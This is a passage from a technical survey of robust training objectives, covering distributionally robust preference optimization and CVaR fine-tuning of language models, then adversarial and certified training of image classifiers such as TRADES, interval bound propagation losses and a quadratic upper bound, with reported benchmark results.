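*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses preferences that change after training. It trains on the worst distribution of preference data near the observed one, and reports better results than standard training when the training and test rewards differ. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that this approach can lower average performance and protects only against the kinds of change included in the chosen set of distributions. Preference labels can also be systematically wrong. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions discarding a fraction of the examples with the highest losses as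 a remedy for outliers.

Reinforcement learning also involves a choice between the average and the worst case, applied to rewards. The usual method samples responses from the model, scores them and trains the model to raise the average score. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead raises the CVaR of the rewards, here the average of the lowest-scoring fraction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines this objective separately for each prompt, so the lowest-scoring fraction consists of the model's worst responses to that prompt.

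The sampling problem in CVaR training on images also arises with language models. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that simple sampling discards every response outside the tail. With a tail fraction of 5%, a developer would have to generate about 20 responses for each one that contributes to training.

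## Mixing two losses with a fixed weight

WARDEN and most other reweighting methods compute their weights from the losses. A developer can instead pick two losses and fix the weight of each before training starts. A common choice mixes the loss on the clean image with the loss under attack:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The mixture is ordinary training at $\lambda=0$ and standard adversarial training at $\lambda=1$. It adds little computation, since with seven rounds of PGD it takes nine forward and backward passes per image instead of eight.

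The table shows how an image's gradient weight divides between its clean and its attacked loss.

| Objective | Losses 0.1 and 0.2 | Losses 0.4 and 2.0 | Losses 0.4 and 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture, $\lambda=50\%$ | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| q-norm, $q=2$ | 33%, 67% | 17%, 83% | 9%, 91% |
| Tilted loss, $t=1$ | 48%, 52% | 17%, 83% | 3%, 97% |

The q-norm and the tilted loss shift weight to the attacked loss as it rises, but the fixed mixture doesn't.

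The worst-case term in the mixture also doesn't depend on how rare a bad perturbation is. If the loss is $L$ on one perturbation in a million and zero elsewhere, the q-norm at $q=10$ is about a quarter of $L$. The mixture at $\lambda=50\%$ is about half of $L$, and it stays there even if the perturbation is rarer, as long as the attack finds it.

### TRADES

Hongyang Zhang, Eric Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changed the second loss. A model fails under attack either because it already misclassifies the clean image or because the attack pushes a correctly classified image across the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of failure:

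$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ stands for the model's predicted probabilities. The second term doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

In CIFAR-10 tests, training on a mixture of the label losses on clean and attacked images gave 85.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.9% under a 20-step PGD attack. TRADES with $\beta=6$ gave 84.9% on clean images and 56.6% under the attack. In the 2025 benchmark, TRADES led PGD training by only 2.7 points under AutoAttack.

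Increasing the weight $\beta$ has diminishing returns. With a ResNet-18, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising $\beta$ further to 5 increased accuracy under PGD by only six points and lowered clean accuracy by more than five.

A low $\beta$ can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), Jonathan Li, Ren-Wei Liang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-100 models at each setting and compared PGD with an attack that uses no gradients. With batches of 256, PGD overstated robustness by at least eight points in all ten runs at $\beta=1$, in seven at $\beta=3$ and in none at $\beta=6$. One of the affected models had 28.7% accuracy under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack. Training had made its gradients useless to PGD, a problem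 known as gradient masking. Researchers still use $\beta=6$ when they run TRADES as a baseline, as in *SORA* (2026).

### Conflicting gradients

In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) object to fixed weights because the clean and attacked losses can pull the parameters in different directions. If the two gradients are opposite and equally long, an equal mixture produces no step. In a small experiment on digits, their measure of this conflict grew roughly with the square of the perturbation limit. Their method adds more of the clean gradient when the two directions diverge, and uses only the clean gradient when they are close.

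Cancelling gradients aren't necessarily a failure, because the weighted gradients also cancel at the minimum of any mixture. On CIFAR-10, the new method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 47.0% to 74.4%, but the same model's accuracy was only 63.0% under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. A gap of 11 points between two such similar attacks suggests gradient masking, which is a reason to be cautious about the reported gains.

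### Why the attacked loss is rough

Mixing in the clean loss can also make training more stable. Suppose two perturbations have losses of $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$ for a single parameter $\theta$. The attacked loss is the larger of the two, $1+|\theta|$. Its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at $\theta=0$, where the worst perturbation changes. Mixing it with a smooth clean loss, with weight $\lambda$ on the attacked loss, shrinks the jump from 2 to $2\lambda$.

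*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies a case where these jumps are especially large. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels but can change each of them by any amount. A slight change in the parameters can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels.

For parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with worst perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, they prove that the gradients of the mixture differ by at most

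$$A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+\lambda B\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+2(1+\lambda)C,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on how fast the model's scores and their gradients change. The middle term describes the jump. On CIFAR-10, two sparse perturbations of 120 pixels each can be up to 26.8 apart in straight-line distance, compared with 3.5 for two perturbations within 8/255. The last term is loose, since it stays positive at $\lambda=0$, where the objective is the clean loss and has no such jumps.

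Training against 20 steps of a sparse attack is slow, taking more than five hours on CIFAR-10, but training against a single step fails. One model trained this way correctly classified 77.5% of clean images, 90.4% of images under the one-step attack and none under a combination of stronger attacks. Shrinking the one-step perturbations didn't reveal the weakness, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that the single step picks the wrong pixels rather than the wrong amount of change.

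The fixed mixture is one way to smooth the loss. Another is to use soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes instead of giving the correct class 100%. Soft labels limit how steeply the loss can change with the parameters, but in the theory they don't reduce the jumps in its gradient. TRADES combines both methods, because its second term uses the clean prediction as a soft label for the attacked image.

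The table gives accuracy under the strong combined attack, which could change 20 pixels. All the models were trained against a single-step attack. The soft labels in the last two columns are running averages of the model's earlier predictions.

| Training loss | No additions | With soft labels | With soft labels and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked loss | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Fixed mixture | 2.6% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
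| TRADES, attack on the label loss | 31.0% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, attack on its own penalty | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The fixed mixture adds almost nothing on its own and lowers accuracy in the last column. Soft labels help much more, though the method that provides them also reweights images by the model's confidence, which may account for part of the gain. TRADES does best, so the choice of comparison for the attacked prediction seems to matter more than the mixing itself.

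The best one-step model took 50 minutes to train. Training against 20 steps with the same additions took 5 hours and 22 minutes and reached 65.5%, only 2.5 points more. Clean accuracy was about 82% for both.

### Between an attack and a proof

A mixture can also combine two estimates of the worst-case loss. The loss from an attack is a lower bound on the true maximum, and a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the label, can compute an upper bound.

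Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least compute of these bounds. It replaces every pixel with the range of values it may take, then computes the range of every later quantity in the network. The ranges become too wide because IBP ignores how quantities depend on each other. If $u$ lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives $u-u$ a range of −2 to 2, although $u-u$ is always zero.

Networks trained on the IBP bound are easy to verify but less accurate, while networks trained on the attack's loss are accurate but verifiers can't verify them in a reasonable time. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) study losses that move continuously from one to the other. They call such a loss expressive if it equals the attack's loss at $\lambda=0$, equals the verifier's bound at $\lambda=1$ and rises steadily in between.

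Standard adversarial training is already at $\lambda=0$, so this scale doesn't run from the average case to the worst case. Increasing $\lambda$ shifts weight from an estimate of the worst-case loss that may be too low to one that may be too high.

Several formulas meet the definition:

- MTL-IBP mixes the losses, $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda L_{\text{bound}}$.
- CC-IBP mixes the model's scores instead. It takes the correct class's lead over each other class under attack, mixes it with the verifier's lower bound on that lead, and computes the loss from the result.
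- Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the losses, $L_{\text{attack}}^{1-\lambda}\,L_{\text{bound}}^{\lambda}$.
- SABR, an earlier method, computes the IBP bound over a smaller box of perturbations that contains the attacked image. Here $\lambda$ is the size of the box relative to the full perturbation set.

When an attack's loss is 0.4 and the bound is 2.0, $\lambda=50\%$ gives a combined loss of 1.2 with MTL-IBP, 0.89 with Exp-IBP and, with two classes, 1.02 with CC-IBP. Only MTL-IBP puts fixed weights on the gradients of the two losses. In this example, Exp-IBP puts 83% of the weight on the gradient of the lower loss, whereas a q-norm favors the higher one.

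The table gives clean accuracy followed by verified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the model is correct under every allowed perturbation.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP bound alone | 68.1%, 56.2% | 48.9%, 35.0% | 25.4%, 19.9% |
| SABR, as published | 79.9%, 63.3% | 52.4%, 35.1% | 29.0%, 21.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1%, 63.2% | 53.4%, 35.4% | 37.6%, 26.1% |
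| CC-IBP | 80.1%, 63.8% | 53.7%, 35.3% | 38.6%, 26.4% |

Moving away from the pure bound improved both kinds of accuracy, although the gain in verified accuracy at 8/255 was tiny. The formula mattered less, since SABR did about as well as the new losses on Tiny-ImageNet when De Palma and colleagues tuned it carefully. They chose the settings using the test images, as is common in this field, so all these figures may be slightly too high.

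The best $\lambda$ depends on the size of the perturbations. It was about 50% at 8/255, but at 2/255 it was about 1% for CC-IBP and between 0.1% and 1% for MTL-IBP. The final check uses a slower verifier that splits a hard problem into many easier ones. This works well for small perturbations, so training doesn't have to make the network as easy to verify.

A closer estimate of the worst case didn't always give a better model. De Palma and colleagues ran the slower verifier on 100 held-out images to get a tighter bound on the worst-case loss. The model with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss had a training loss above this bound at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Developers therefore have to choose $\lambda$ by its results rather than by how closely the mixture approximates the maximum.

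### Learning from a robust teacher

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) narrows the remaining gap in clean accuracy with a second network, the teacher. The teacher has the same architecture as the student but uses ordinary PGD training. The student trains on an expressive loss plus a penalty for the distance between its features (the values just before the last layer) and the teacher's. The teacher receives the clean image, and the penalty estimates the largest distance that any perturbation of the student's input could cause. With CC-IBP, this estimate mixes the student's features under attack with their IBP bounds, using the same $\lambda$ as the loss.

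Over six runs, the teacher raised CC-IBP's mean clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 41.3% to 43.9% and its mean verified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.8% to 81.6% and verified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point, and verified accuracy barely changed. MTL-IBP and SABR also improved at the smaller perturbation limits, but not clearly at 8/255.

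The teachers are almost impossible to verify. At 2/255, the CIFAR-10 teacher had 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the 500 images it checked. The student had 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.4% verified robustness. The teacher's 1.2% doesn't mean that attacks would succeed on the other images, because the teacher may be robust on many for which the verifier runs out of time.

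### A quadratic upper bound

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the attacked loss with a sum of three terms whose coefficients are fixed. Write $f$ for the model's scores on the clean image, $f'$ for its scores on the attacked one, $p$ for the clean predicted probabilities and $y$ for the label as a list of zeros with a single one. Then

$$L(f')\;\le\;L(f)+(f'-f)^{\top}(p-y)+\tfrac14\|f'-f\|^2.$$

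The right-hand side starts from the clean loss and its slope. The last term allows for the curvature of cross-entropy, whose second derivative in any direction of the scores is at most ½. The right-hand side bounds the loss only at the perturbation that the attack found, so unlike the IBP bound, it can be lower than the worst-case loss.

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 points on the clean image. If the attack moves each score by 1 point and erases the lead, the attacked loss is 0.69 and the bound is 0.87. If it moves each score by 4 points, the attacked loss is 6.0 and the bound is 9.1. The squared term also penalises changes that favour the correct class, so training pushes the scores to stay the same under attack, as TRADES does with the probabilities.

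You and Lee warn that the bound's large gradients can lower clean accuracy too much late in training, so they also test a schedule that starts with the bound and gradually shifts to the attacked loss. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. N-FGSM and FGSM-RS are one-step attacks that start from random points, and N-FGSM uses stronger noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Hours |
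|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.3% | 43.3% | 0.86 |
| FGSM-RS, bound | 71.1% | 38.5% | 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% | 45.2% | 0.58 |
| N-FGSM, bound | 80.8% | 47.0% | 0.70 |
| PGD | 81.5% | 48.3% | 2.34 |
| PGD, bound | 80.2% | 49.9% | 2.64 |
| PGD, schedule | 82.8% | 49.0% | 2.64 |
| TRADES | 82.1% | 50.2% | 3.50 |

The bound adds 13% to PGD training time and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points. TRADES is slightly better on both measures of accuracy but takes longer. The bound makes results worse with FGSM-RS. You and Lee attribute this to poor perturbations, since smoothing the loss around them doesn't protect against better ones.

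The gains for N-FGSM are less certain than they appear in the table. In a second experiment at the same limit, N-FGSM without the bound reached 49.0%. This is 3.8 points higher than in the table, a difference about twice as large as the gain from the bound.

That second experiment also varied the perturbation limit. The bound raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by 2.1 percentage points at 4/255, 1.7 at 8/255, 1.4 at 12/255 and 0.7 at 16/255. You and Lee attribute the shrinking gain to the bound becoming looser as perturbations grow. But accuracy without the bound also fell, from 68.0% at the smallest limit to 24.5% at the largest, and the gain was about 3% of that accuracy at both limits.
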